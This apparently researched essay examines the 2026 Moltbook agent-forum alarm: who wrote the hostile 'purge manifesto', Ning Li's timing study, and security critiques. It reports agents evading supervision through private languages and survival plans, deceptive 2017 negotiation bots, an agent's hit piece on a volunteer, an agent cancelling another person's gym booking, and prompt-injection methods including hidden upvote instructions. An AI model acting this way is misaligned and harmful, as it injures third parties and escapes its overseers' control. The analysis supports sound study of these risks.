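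By 1 August, the story had also spread across the British press. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) opened by saying that Facebook had "abandoned an experiment". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) quoted, with some scorn, The Sun's question "Are machines taking over?" and the Australian channel Seven News's phrase "artificial intelligence emergency". *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program* (McKay, 2017) quotes a headline in which Facebook's engineers "panic" and "pull plug on AI".

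A small part of these reports was true. Mike Lewis, the paper's lead author, told Snopes that the team had stopped some experiments because the bots were not using English words as people do. The team then ran new ones that rewarded proper English. "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down," he said. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" in a Facebook post quoted in Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017). He wrote that if changing an experiment's settings counted as shutting down AI, every researcher would be shutting down AI whenever they stopped a job on a computer.

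The headlines were about the gibberish, but the paper also contained a result that might have interested people who worry about AI. Some bots pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could give it up later as a concession. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the bots had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to.

Neither prompting nor imitation can explain the 2017 alarm. Nobody had told the bots to write nonsense, and the nonsense was unlike the human dialogues they had learned from. The bots were discussing hats and balls, and reporters and readers imagined the danger. This is strong evidence that projection alone can cause a panic about machines, but not that every later alarm is false.

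### Why Batra saw the same reaction in 2026

Batra was running an AI agent company called Yutori when Kahn interviewed him about Moltbook on 3 February 2026. He said he felt he was watching "that same movie play out over and over again". He thought people wanted to find intention and agency in things that had "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations", and that their reactions revealed more about them than about the bots.

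Kahn and Batra did not claim that the machines were doing the same thing in both cases. The 2017 language emerged during training because it helped the bots score points. Kahn read one bot's "i i can i i i everything else" to mean that it would take three items and leave the rest. Agents on Moltbook ran on models that had already been trained. Nothing they posted or read there changed those models, so they could not have learned on the forum that secrecy was useful.

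Kahn thought one agent's request for a private channel more likely came from its training data, where such requests are common. Robots in science fiction conspire, and people on Reddit constantly ask to continue a conversation in private messages. The proposals for a secret language, which alarmed people, were written in plain English.

The training data probably also included press coverage of the 2017 bots. Batra found this ironic and called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo". A mistaken story about bots inventing a secret language may have helped later bots write about inventing one, though he did not identify a specific post that came from it.

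Kahn's account needs two qualifications. He wrote that models of this kind learn "only a tiny bit" through reinforcement learning, which understates how much developers were already using it to train models for work as agents. The models did not change, but OpenClaw agents keep notes in memory files, so an agent could carry a theme from one visit to the next. Neither point shows that an agent's request for privacy was a learned strategy.

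Kahn also thinks future agents that learn continuously and have to cooperate might well develop ways of communicating that people struggle to follow. He cites experiments at OpenAI in which agents developed simple languages to coordinate on tasks. On that view, although only the purge manifesto mentioned killing anyone, the 2017 gibberish was better evidence of what training can do.

### Whether imitation is harmless

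The most serious reply to the theatre view is that, even if nearly all of it is right, an agent that only imitates a hostile machine can still do damage if it has real tools, because it may imitate the machine's actions as well as its speeches. Kahn himself concedes this, writing that the difference between imitating a plot and actually plotting "may become somewhat moot".

He compares Moltbook with WW, a Facebook project from 2021 in which researchers filled a copy of the social network with bots that simulated users. The WW bots could not reach anything outside the simulation, while agents on Moltbook could act on their owners' computers and across the internet.

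Weatherby's essay has the same problem. He reassures readers that everything on Moltbook is still text, but he also argues that agents matter because they turn language into a way of controlling machines. A post can work as an instruction to an agent, so his reassurance is sound for a chatbot that can only talk but much weaker for an agent with access to someone's email. Brown also accepts that AIs could prompt one another to use their tools, although she does not expect them to start a nuclear war.

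A case from the same month shows how easily copying a genre can harm someone. Spiers's *Revenge of the Angry Bot* describes how a bot wrote a hit piece about Scott Shambaugh, a Colorado engineer who volunteered for the Python code library matplotlib, after he rejected its code. Imitation may well explain the bot's tone, since angry posts about unfair gatekeepers are common online, but the post still publicly attacked a real person.

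This reply implies that "only imitation" describes where a post came from, while the danger depends on what the agents that write or read it can do. It does not support the uprising view, because it gives no reason to believe that the author of the purge manifesto intended to carry it out.

Kahn was right to write "somewhat", because the difference between playing a part and having a hostile goal still matters for preventing harm. An agent playing a part follows the text in front of it, so its owner may be able to stop it by changing its instructions. An agent that had learned a hostile goal in training would probably keep pursuing it after the conversation moved on, and would have a reason to hide it. The closest Moltbook story to this is the unverified one about the agent that locked its owner out of his accounts, and in that story the owner had given the agent its goal.

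## The view that the posts proved little but AI agents are still dangerous

Many people who thought the posts were mostly performance still worried about AI agents. Those concerned with the long-term risks of AI saw the forum as a clumsy imitation of a revolt that later agents might carry out competently. Security specialists thought the talk of revolt was irrelevant because the danger came from owners having given their passwords and inboxes to software that strangers could manipulate.

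### Alexander's test of causes and effects

Scott Alexander made the fullest case on the AI-risk side in his second tour of the forum, published on 2 February. He asked whether a post has real causes and effects, which an outsider could in principle check. He set aside whether agents are conscious or truly care about what they write, because nobody may ever find out.

A post has real causes if it reflects something true about the agent's activity outside the forum. Alexander imagined an agent that complains about hating its work on a cryptocurrency site. One could check whether the site exists, and whether the agent complains more when the code has more bugs or the owner keeps changing the requirements. If the owner then told it to make money with either another crypto site or an online shop, and its earlier complaints made it more likely to choose the shop, "annoyed" would be a fair description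 of its state, whether or not it feels anything.

A post has real effects if it changes what agents do elsewhere. Alexander gives one example of an agents' religion that forbids using software tools on the Sabbath. If agents held up programmers' projects one day a week because they were observing the Sabbath, the religion would be real in the sense most people care about.

Alexander thought these criteria partly remove the difference between pretending and doing. He described someone who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair and stays in character so faithfully that they gather a horde, rob the bank and overthrow the mayor. By then, he argued, it no longer matters whether they are acting. Likewise, an AI that "pretends" to write a program and produces one that works has written a program.

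Alexander judged Moltbook "not too real yet". The agents had founded religions, political movements and scams, but had abandoned most of them within days. He linked this to a measurement showing that Claude Opus 4.5, the model many of them used, could complete about half of the tasks that take a person four hours. A person can invent a religion and write its manifesto in four hours, but cannot build a following. He suspected that the few lasting projects relied on human help or a standing instruction, even where the agents' owners denied it.

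### Applying the test to the purge manifesto

The purge manifesto had no real effects, and nobody can tell whether it had a real cause without the owner's instructions and a record of what else the agent did. A real cause might be that the agent resented its work and also did it badly or tried to avoid it. The account's name, "evil", suggests that a person chose the character. Alexander found stock characters "maximally boring" and thought that an agent told exactly what to do was only following orders, not even pretending in an interesting way.

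No agent is known to have acted on the manifesto, though other agents argued with it. Hunt's *72 hours of AI civilization* mentions "organized counterarguments" and quotes one agent's comment: "We speedran human civilization and arrived at revolutionary manifestos on schedule." Alexander's test counts a post's influence on the forum, but this post mostly led other agents to oppose its author. The manifesto had its largest effect on people, and their alarm is not evidence of what an agent would do.

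Alexander qualified his verdict. He wrote that the length of task AI can handle was doubling about every five months, so a four-hour limit would become sixteen hours in ten months. He noted that the measurement comes from programming tasks and that researchers dispute how far it extends to other work. He added that whatever happened would happen fast. The forum had 100,000 posts after four days, and agents and their owners had built imitations of several other websites for agents to use, probably within hours of thinking of them.

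The last caveat concerned the training meant to stop models from doing harm. Alexander theorized that if the agents became more competent, "their fake evil plotting would converge to real evil plotting", though their training should prevent this. He did not know whether the agents would at some point step back and say that it had only been a game, or whether training that works in a chat window would fail once someone told the model it was a lobster on a forum. For Alexander, then, a hostile post that a model wrote has some value as evidence even if it is pure role-play, because it shows that the training did not stop the model from playing the part.

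He hoped AI companies would not react by cutting the agents off. If AIs were going to behave strangely, he preferred to see it while they were "silly lobster-Redditors" that people could easily shut down.

### What others concerned with AI risk concluded

Harlan Stewart had traced some of the most widely shared screenshots to people promoting their own products, but this did not make him less worried about AI. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, quotes him as saying that agents acting on their own are "not science fiction". He said the industry's explicit goal was to build agents that could do anything a human can do, "but better", and that it was making progress quickly. His argument does not rely on Moltbook, so it is about as strong whether the posts are fake or genuine.

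The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, relied more on the posts. Its newsletter issue *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* lists the behaviour that had alarmed observers, but does not include the purge manifesto. Most of the examples are about agents escaping supervision, such as the proposals for a private language and encrypted channels. In one example, an agent reflected that its existence depended on people and set out what it would need to survive without them, including money, portable memory and a dead man's switch (a mechanism that triggers if its operator goes silent).

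The newsletter includes the story of the agent that locked its owner out of his accounts, but qualifies it with "allegedly". A reader asked in the comments whether there was convincing evidence for it. Alexander thought there was "no way" the story was real, because it would have required far more intelligence and initiative than any other agent of this kind had shown.

The Center acknowledged that agents, pranksters or people steering an agent could have produced the posts. It still called the results "a harbinger", partly because watching agents interact can reveal an individual agent's tendencies. The caveat weakens this reason, since a post reveals an agent's tendencies only if the agent wrote it freely. The Center's sounder reason is that groups of interacting systems are hard to predict, and Moltbook showed how easily someone could assemble a large group with few controls.

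Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, agreed that the posts were imitation but was still uneasy. He told the Associated Press that an agent sent to Moltbook will write "something that looks very much like a Reddit comment with AI tropes". On X, in remarks that Çıtak reports, he said the forum was giving many AIs "a shared fictional context". He expected coordinated storylines to lead to "very weird outcomes", in which people would struggle to tell role-play from anything else. If many agents carry on the same story and some of them have tools, the story can affect how they use those tools. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, also argued that agents connected to real systems can cause coordinated havoc, even without consciousness, malice or a common plan.

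Some people valued the episode as a preview of a "take-off", a period in which AI advances faster than people can follow. The commenter on PauseAI's article who insisted that the harms were mundane had also spent a few hours watching the forum, trying to tell jokers and crypto scammers from agents acting on their own. "It was too large, too fast," the commenter wrote, and called the experience "visceral" despite being sure that all was well for now. This is evidence about how people cope with a flood of machine-written text, and the confusion would have been much the same if people had prompted most of it.

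### What Karpathy kept and what he withdrew

People came to cite Andrej Karpathy's remarks as examples of both the excitement and the disappointment over Moltbook. In his first post, he called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently" and wrote that agents were "self-organizing" and discussing how to speak privately.

By late on Friday 30 January, Andrej Karpathy was answering people who accused him of overhyping Moltbook. He wrote that the site was "a dumpster fire", full of spam, scams and posts that people had prompted or faked to make money from attention. He advised against running the software. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him as saying he had tried it only on an isolated system and "even then I was scared".

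Huamani describes this as backtracking, which is partly right. Karpathy conceded that he might be overhyping "what you see today", and once he had accepted that people were behind many of the posts, the claim that the agents were organising themselves had little support left. But he kept his view of where the technology was heading. In the passage quoted in *Welcome to Moltbook*, he distinguishes people who look at "the current point" from people who look at "the current slope", and says he is "pretty sure" that he is not overhyping large networks of autonomous agents in principle. He thought "viruses of text" that spread from agent to agent might follow, as might delusions in both agents and people.

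Press reports often placed Andrej Karpathy's "dumpster fire" remark after the security revelations, but Ma dates it to before Wiz published its findings on 2 February. The forum's low quality and the software's danger were enough to change Karpathy's tone.

He called the network unprecedented because it connected 150,000 agents, each with its own data, tools and instructions. But that figure was the site's count of registered accounts, most of which never posted. He overestimated the network's current size, which weakens his argument about scale, though the trend may still be steep.

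Three weeks later, in late February, Karpathy objected to OpenClaw and the way people ran it, but he had bought a small computer to experiment with agents of this kind. *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"* (Willison, 2026) quotes him as saying he was "a bit sus'd to run OpenClaw specifically" but found the general idea "an awesome, exciting new layer of the AI stack". He liked the look of a rival, NanoClaw, because its core was only about 4,000 lines of code, short enough for a person to check, and because it ran everything in sealed-off compartments by default.

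### Security as the real story

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, did not fear that the bots were becoming conscious. He dismissed one bot's claim to have a sister as "chatbot garbage". But in *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, he argued that the problem was "much deeper than that". OpenClaw reminded him of AutoGPT, a 2023 agent program that he had warned the US Senate about that May. AutoGPT got stuck in loops and made things up, and people soon lost interest. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel told him that OpenClaw was "basically just AutoGPT with more access and worse consequences."

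Hamiel meant access to passwords, databases and more or less everything else on the owner's machine. A phone normally keeps each app away from the others' data, and a browser stops one website from reading what another has stored. An OpenClaw agent runs with its owner's permissions, so those barriers don't contain it. "These systems are operating as 'you,'" Hamiel said. An owner can restrict the agent, but Krebs on Security (2026) observed that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life.

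An agent's access becomes dangerous when it also reads text from strangers, because that text can contain planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection. A language model receives its owner's request and the contents of a web page both as text, and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions to follow. An attacker can hide the planted instructions where a person would not notice them. Simon Willison calls the riskiest combination the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can see private data, reads untrusted text and can send messages out. An attacker can then get the agent to send them that data.

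Moltbook combined these conditions, since agents with access to their owners' accounts came back every few hours to read whatever strangers had posted. Transformer's *Moltbook isn’t an AI zoo. It’s an unsecured AI biolab* adds that a planted instruction can stay in an OpenClaw agent's memory files and take effect later. Roytburg wrote that "potentially millions of agents" could pick up a malicious instruction from a post. That estimate is too high, given that the agents had about 17,000 owners and many accounts were silent, but an attacker can seriously harm an owner through a single agent with wide access to the owner's accounts.

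On this view, the extinction talk drew attention away from the danger of AI agents. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports that security researchers considered the spectacle "a distraction" and that the plots against humanity appeared "largely fake". George Chalhoub of University College London called the conversations "mostly performative", but also "a live demo of everything security researchers have warned about with AI agents". Willison said Moltbook was his current pick for the project most likely to end in a "Challenger disaster", a reference to the space shuttle that exploded in 1986 after safety warnings were ignored.

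Some of the harm had already begun. Nolan cites a report of 14 fake skills that appeared on ClawHub within days, posing as cryptocurrency trading tools while infecting the computers of people who installed them. One reached ClawHub's front page. Wiz had also found that outsiders could rewrite posts on Moltbook, so even a post from a familiar agent might have contained instructions from a stranger.

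Marcus told readers who cared about their security or privacy not to use OpenClaw, and not to type a password on a friend's computer that had it installed. Zvi Mowshowitz was less strict, writing that owners could connect an agent to Moltbook or give it information worth stealing, but should never do both. Few people seemed to follow such advice. Transformer found that demand was still growing after a week of bad headlines and suggested that people were getting used to the risk because nothing had gone wrong for them yet. Kantrowitz (2026) wrote in *MoltBook Is A Warning* that the thousands of owners who connected their bots anyway showed "how eager people might be to give control to AI".

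In a post about Moltbook on 3 March, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier endorsed the puppetry explanation and an argument about trust, rather than discussing the security of agents. The argument draws on what Juergen Nittner II calls the "LOL WUT Theory", which predicts that AI-generated content will become so easy to make and so hard to detect that the only rational response to anything online is "bewildered disbelief". On this argument, Moltbook was a preview because nobody could tell who was writing. Several of Schneier's readers objected that people can still judge a claim by the reputation of its source. Reputation can help people judge a newspaper's claims, but it did not help anyone looking at a screenshot of an account called "evil".

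### Whether the content of the posts matters

Both groups said that the posts proved little, but they disagreed about whether anyone should read them. Alexander, Mollick and the Center for AI Safety thought that agents' posts can show how agents behave in unfamiliar surroundings and can influence what other agents do next. Security specialists saw a post mainly as a way to deliver instructions. A dull message about calendars that carries a hidden command is more dangerous than the purge manifesto, which no agent on the forum could carry out.

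Alexander expected agents to become dangerous as they grew competent enough to finish what they started, while Marcus thought they were already dangerous because they understood so little and were so easily fooled. These fears lead to different advice. Alexander wanted the experiment to continue in public, and Mowshowitz welcomed an early warning that would do little harm, mostly to people who had ignored obvious risks. Marcus wanted people to stop using the software. Better security would address much of Marcus's worry, but it would not settle what an agent might do with access its owner had deliberately given it.

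The case of Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer programmer whom an agent attacked in a hit piece, is hard to reconcile with the view that content is irrelevant. His account, which Willison shared, describes harm from what the agent published, not from a stolen password. 12 Grams of Carbon's *OpenClaw is dangerous* connects the episode to Moltbook and likewise argues that an agent can do damage without intending to.

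In *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent*, technology policy researcher Michelle De Mooy (2026) tries to combine the two positions. She accepts that Moltbook was largely people operating through AI proxies, but argues that interactions between agents can still cause harm even when no single model breaks a rule. Her best evidence is a Stanford study, unrelated to Moltbook, in which models competing for engagement spread more disinformation even though they were instructed to be truthful. Her other main example, the exposed keys, is weaker support because an ordinary check of the database's configuration would have caught the problem whether or not agents ever interacted.

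### Whether any finding could refute this view

Critics can fairly complain that no discovery about who wrote the posts would count against the view that they are a warning. Even if people wrote them, supporters of this view can say that next time might be different. Kantrowitz invites this complaint by writing in a subtitle that the network was "mostly roleplaying this time" and asking what happens when it's not. Mowshowitz also invites it by arguing that particular viral posts may be fake while the general pattern is real. Someone who already believes in the pattern can dismiss each exposed fake as an unlucky example.

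The best reply is that the view includes claims people can check, about what agents can access and what they do, and was never mainly about who wrote the posts. In one early test, reproduced in *Welcome to Moltbook*, Lucas Valbuena ran a security tool called ZeroLeaks against OpenClaw and reported that 91% of attempts to plant instructions succeeded. If nearly all had failed, Marcus's case would have been much weaker. A single test is weak evidence about other models and settings, but anyone can repeat it.

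Agents' actions can also be checked, and later cases showed the danger without any anti-human posts on Moltbook. In August 2026, Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent that had found a flaw in an Australian gym's booking site. It cancelled the place of the person at the top of a waiting list, which moved its owner from fourth to third. The agent described this as a test and reported that "it actually went through". Agents sometimes claim to have done things they haven't, but this claim could be checked against the gym's records. A month earlier, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

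The reply works less well for the AI-risk side, because its larger claims concern agents that do not exist yet. Alexander did more than most to make his claims testable. He said in advance that if agents held even a small strike on 1 March, he would move towards calling Moltbook "interestingly 'real'". The Center for AI Safety attached no such condition to its "harbinger" claim.

Basing the case on agents' access and conduct also has a drawback, because the hostile posts then add almost nothing to it. The argument was complete before Moltbook opened. Marcus had warned about agents with too much access in 2023, and he and Hamiel had described the danger of hidden instructions in August 2025, five months before the forum's launch. Moltbook gave them a vivid example and a much larger audience.

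## What could be known about who wrote the posts, and when

At the end of January, nobody outside Moltbook could check whether an agent had written the purge manifesto without a person telling it to. Information about who was posting came out piecemeal over the next two weeks. Some of it showed that people had produced the alarming posts, but most of it showed only that they could easily have done so.

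### The first days

Moltbook opened on 28 January. Ning Li, of Tsinghua University's school of economics and management, later dated the first anti-human post to 01:01 UTC on 30 January. The same day, Scott Alexander warned on Astral Codex Ten that a person might have initiated any particularly interesting post. On 31 January, as screenshots of the manifesto began to spread, Fortune (2026) gave a similar warning about the most sensational posts. Anyone writing about the manifesto after that could have known that its authorship was in doubt, though nobody had yet traced a particular post.

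Also on 31 January, Riegler and Gautam recorded the manifesto's score as 65,306. They wrote that such totals pointed to widespread engagement from agents, vote manipulation or both. There was reason to suspect manipulation, because their data included an account called "thehackerman" that had published 60 posts, nearly all identical, with hidden text telling any agent that read them to upvote. An agent that obeyed would have voted without judging the content. The manifesto's score was also higher than the total number of accounts, 55,932, in Li's collection of posts and comments up to 10 February. Even if all of them had voted for the manifesto, more than 9,000 votes would have had to come from accounts that had not posted or commented, or from someone inflating the total.

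The same day, 404 Media reported that Moltbook had left a database open, so that anyone could take control of an agent and post anything. The hacker Jameson O'Reilly, who had discovered the flaw, told Gizmodo that an attacker could "fully impersonate any agent on the platform". The obvious candidates for the author of a post had been the agent and its owner, but the flaw meant that it could also be a stranger. Moltbook finished closing the holes at 01:00 UTC on 1 February, according to the timeline in Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, and by then the manifesto was already circulating. A stranger could have written it, but none of these researchers reported evidence that one did.

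Later on 1 February, according to the Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?*, an X user called @KookCapitalLLC posted screenshots of an exchange in which they directed their bot to publish a plan to "overthrow humanity". The exchange showed that an owner could get such a post by asking for it, and it is the early evidence closest in content to the manifesto. The user concluded that everything on Moltbook was "just humans posting through the backend", but a single staged post is not enough to establish that. The Daily Dot added that nobody could say how much of the site was autonomous.

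### Traced screenshots and break-ins

By 2 February, Harlan Stewart had published the first well-known attempt to trace particular posts. He traced two of the three viral screenshots he examined, all about private communication, to people marketing messaging apps. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* quotes his message on X calling the third "a post that doesn't exist". None of the three showed the purge manifesto. This kind of tracing was possible because Moltbook displayed owners' X handles on agents' profiles. A handle can reveal an owner's motive, but not whether the owner dictated the words or just suggested a topic.

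Wiz published its own findings on 2 February. Its researchers had found a key in the code that Moltbook's website sent to visitors' browsers, and the key let them read and change the whole database. They counted roughly 17,000 owners in it, an average of one for every 88 agents. Wiz described the site as "largely humans operating fleets of bots", though the count alone does not show who chose the posts' wording. After Moltbook had stopped outsiders from reading the sensitive tables, the researchers could still edit posts, and they rewrote one to prove it. Wiz said this raised questions about the integrity of all posts, votes and karma scores from when the database was open.

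Journalists then reported on people getting past the rules. On 3 February, Reece Rogers of Wired described how he had posted on the forum himself by copying the commands meant for agents. Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* also mentions his test. Field (2026) reported in The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* that O'Reilly had obtained a verified Moltbook account in the name of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, by tricking Grok into posting the verification phrase on X. A verification tweet was therefore not even reliable evidence that the holder of the X account had agreed to vouch for an agent.

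O'Reilly told Field that he suspected people had scripted some of the most viral posts, but he had not investigated. He thought the scripted share was "close to impossible to measure" because the posts arrived through an API, "so who knows what generated it before it got there". The site received a key and some text, and neither contained the owner's instructions.

The Network Contagion Research Institute came to a similar conclusion after analysing about 47,000 posts from the first three days. It called authorship "fundamentally ambiguous", as Li noted in a paper dated 7 February, and found people could influence posts in several ways the site's design could not prevent. The Washington Post reported that the institute had traced some hostile posts to human users. The two findings are compatible because an investigator can trace a post when its owner leaves clues, but most posts had none.

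### Ning Li's timing test

Li complained that the institute had treated the problem "as a conclusion rather than a challenge to be solved". He thought the timing of posts might show whether a person had prompted them, which their text did not. OpenClaw's heartbeat wakes an agent at fixed intervals, so the posts it makes on its own should be evenly spaced, while posts prompted by a person should be spaced unevenly because people give instructions at irregular times.

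He measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. If an account's gaps are 4.0, 4.2, 3.8 and 4.0 hours, the average is 4 hours, the standard deviation is about 0.14 hours, and the coefficient is about 0.04. If the gaps are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 15 hours, the average is still 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 6.4 hours and the coefficient is about 1.6. Li classed accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

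The first version of the paper covered 91,792 posts, and a later version, with data up to 10 February, covered 226,938. Li scored only accounts with at least five posts, which were 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts. He classed 15.3% of these as regular, 54.8% as irregular and the rest as in between. From 30 January to 2 February, when the alarming posts were spreading, only 9.2% of active accounts were regular.

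Li next looked for the origins of six viral themes. He used keywords to find the earliest matching post for each theme, then checked the timing of that account's posts. The accounts that started the talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency posted at irregular intervals. Those that started the talk of secret languages and the phrase "my human" had posted too little to score. No theme began with a clearly autonomous account.

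The anti-human theme began with an account that scored 0.881, in the middle band. Li's main evidence that people were behind the theme is its decline after Moltbook shut down to fix its security and reset every agent's key. Anti-human content fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% after the site reopened on 3 February, the steepest fall of the six. Li inferred that the posts had depended on owners who now had to reconnect their agents. He also noted that 97.1% of the anti-human content was in top-level posts, not replies, and took this as a sign that people were injecting it. He concluded that the manifestos were probably "human performances staged through AI intermediaries".

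### Whether timing reveals dictation

An agent can post irregularly without its owner's help, because it decides at each check whether it has anything to post. If it checked Moltbook exactly every four hours but posted at a random half of its checks, its coefficient would be about 0.7. If it posted at a random two in nine, its coefficient would be 0.88, almost exactly the score of the account that started the anti-human theme. That account's owner may therefore have intervened often or not at all.

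The shutdown could also make a regular account look irregular. An account with 20 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours, the length Li gives for the shutdown, would score about 1.4 and count as human-influenced. Li says he removed gaps of less than a second, but doesn't mention removing the shutdown. If he left it in, the test misclassified some of the agents that posted most regularly.

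Regular timing doesn't prove autonomy either, since an owner can schedule a dictated text. The accounts that Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day. An agent posting once every four hours would post only six times a day, so many of these accounts must have been following some other schedule. The heartbeat interval is also uncertain. Li assumed at least four hours, but Schlicht told NBC News in Moltbook's first days that agents checked in about every 30 minutes, and Zenity Labs, a security research group, gives the same figure. If Moltbook shortened the interval on 5 February, as *Form Without Function* reports, an agent that followed the old and new instructions would have changed its rhythm halfway through Li's data.

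In the first version of the paper, Li reported that X accounts with no followers owned 28.5% of the agents with the most irregular posting times, but only 18.3% of those with the most regular ones. Irregular agents also wrote more promotional text. Li called this "strong evidence" that his measures were detecting the same thing. In the larger dataset, neither ownership nor content was significantly linked to timing. Li then argued that the measures captured different aspects of an agent's behaviour. That may be true, but the timing test then lacks the independent support he had claimed. He also acknowledged that he had no posts of known authorship, so he could not measure how often the test was wrong.

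This left the restart as his main validation. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% were irregular, which Li compared with 36.9% overall. That baseline matches the first version of the paper. The later version's figure is 54.8%, which makes the difference smaller, though still large. Attentive owners could also explain the difference. Every agent needed a new key, so agents with attentive owners would have returned first, and an owner can fix an agent at once without deciding what it writes.

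Li's account of the restart is inconsistent. To explain why nearly half of the active accounts were regular between 3 and 6 February, he writes that heartbeat agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before their owners re-engaged, but elsewhere he argues that human-influenced agents came back first. He also puts the shutdown at 17:35 UTC on 31 January and the reopening at 13:25 UTC on 3 February, which is almost 68 hours, not 44. Wiz was still editing posts early on 1 February, and a shutdown that afternoon would give 44 hours, so the date is probably a slip. If so, Li's before-and-after comparison leaves out a day of posts from the height of the alarm.

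Anti-human posts did fall in Li's data, but agents can stop posting about a subject for many reasons. Li classed any theme whose share fell by more than half as "likely human-seeded" unless it matched Moltbook's own suggestions. A passing fad would meet that test. Agents on a heartbeat respond to what they see in the feed, so they would also have dropped the subject once the manifestos were no longer there. Regular accounts disappeared too, with 474 of the 629 that Li had classed as autonomous in his first period posting nothing in the second. The size of the fall is also uncertain, since the first version of the paper put it at about threefold and the later one at about sevenfold. One of the keywords, "humans are", would catch both "Humans are a failure" and a friendly post about how humans are doing their best.

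No theme began with a clearly autonomous account, which is also unsurprising. Only four of the six originating accounts had a score, and since 15.3% of scored accounts had regular timing, four picked at random would include no regular account about half the time. The later version's abstract attributes four themes to accounts with irregular timing, but the paper's results show only three. The fourth, the anti-human theme, began with an account that had a middling score.

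Timing is much better at showing that accounts are working together. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments he collected up to 5 February. On the 877 posts where two or more of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which is very unlikely to happen by chance if the agents were independent. But almost all of this activity happened on 5 February, days after the manifesto had made the news.

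Li wrote the paper in under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and warned that errors might remain. His results make it likely that people were involved in much of what went viral, but they do not support his statement that the viral narratives were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

### What later work added

GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, tested the wording of posts instead of their timing. It classified only eight posts in its sample as human-written, though it found that human posts had a bigger footprint. If the detector was right, people rarely typed the posts themselves. This is compatible with Li's conclusion, because a model's text looks machine-written whether or not the agent's owner asked for the post.

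In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied nine days of the forum and found 21 times as much pro-human as anti-human sentiment. They described agents as "spontaneously" developing governments and religions, while Li attributed Crustafarianism to people. Counting what posts contain cannot settle that disagreement. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to explain what agents wrote by the design of their software. A post can result from that design rather than from an owner's dictation or an agent's free choice.

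On 26 February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* still described identities on the site as "ambiguous" because of weak verification and badly managed keys. In June, the security company 10a Labs said in *When Agents Talk* that it still could not be sure an agent had written any given post, because the site's puzzle did not keep people out.

### What this means for the purge manifesto

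The account "evil" had certainly published the manifesto by 31 January. An owner could have ordered the text, a person could have posted it directly, and a stranger could have hijacked the account.

A person probably chose the villainous character of the account "evil", as its name suggests. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says of "AdolfHitler" and "thehackerman", the forum's most prolific manipulators, that "they were instructed to have this behaviour". His remark was not about "evil", so it is suggestive evidence at best. A language model probably produced the wording, if GPTZero's sample is a fair guide, but this is less certain for a post that became so popular.

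Li's study adds little about this post. He traced the anti-human theme to its earliest keyword match, and his timing test needs at least five posts from an account, while Riegler and Gautam list only two by the account "evil". Even a clear score would have described the account's posting habits without showing where this post came from.

It is unknown whether the owner asked for a manifesto, dictated it, or only set up a hostile personality and left the agent to post. It is also unknown how many of the 65,306 votes came from agents that had read the post. The X handle on the account's profile could have identified the person who vouched for the agent, but it could not have shown what they told it to write. An investigator would need the agent's personality file, the owner's messages to it and a log of the commands it ran to find that out, and an OpenClaw owner normally keeps all of these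 on their own computer.

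## How news reports handled doubts about who wrote the posts

Reporters had no way to find out who wrote the purge manifesto, but they could include a provenance caveat, a statement that a post's author is unknown or may be human. By 31 January they had good reason to include one, because Scott Alexander and Fortune had both warned that people might be behind the most striking posts. Reports from the following week differed in whether they included a caveat and how far into the report it appeared.

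Many reports also reassured readers by explaining that the bots were only imitating science fiction. That explanation leaves out the doubts about who wrote the posts, so readers may still believe that a bot chose to act like a villain.

The reports discussed here are not a representative sample, so the proportions among them can't be generalized to the press as a whole. No researcher appears to have published a systematic content analysis of the Moltbook coverage. The closest is *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), an October study of AI news in general. It classed the moral framing of each story as caution, innovation, both or neither. The keywords for caution include "risk", "safety" and "trust", and those for innovation include "growth" and "progress". A report that took the manifesto at face value and a report that questioned it could both count as caution, so this method would not distinguish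 between them.

### Where a dozen reports put the caveat

Two of the shortest reports did not mention that a person might have written or ordered the posts. *'We Are the New Gods'* (Small, 2026), a three-paragraph item for Entrepreneur dated 2 February, quoted five sentences of the manifesto and attributed them to "an AI bot named 'evil'". Small also wrote that the agents communicate "without humans monitoring what they say", although anyone could read the forum. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, likewise quoted the manifesto as the words of an AI bot. It ended with a warning from experts that AI-only networks could encourage role-playing, but they meant role-playing by bots.

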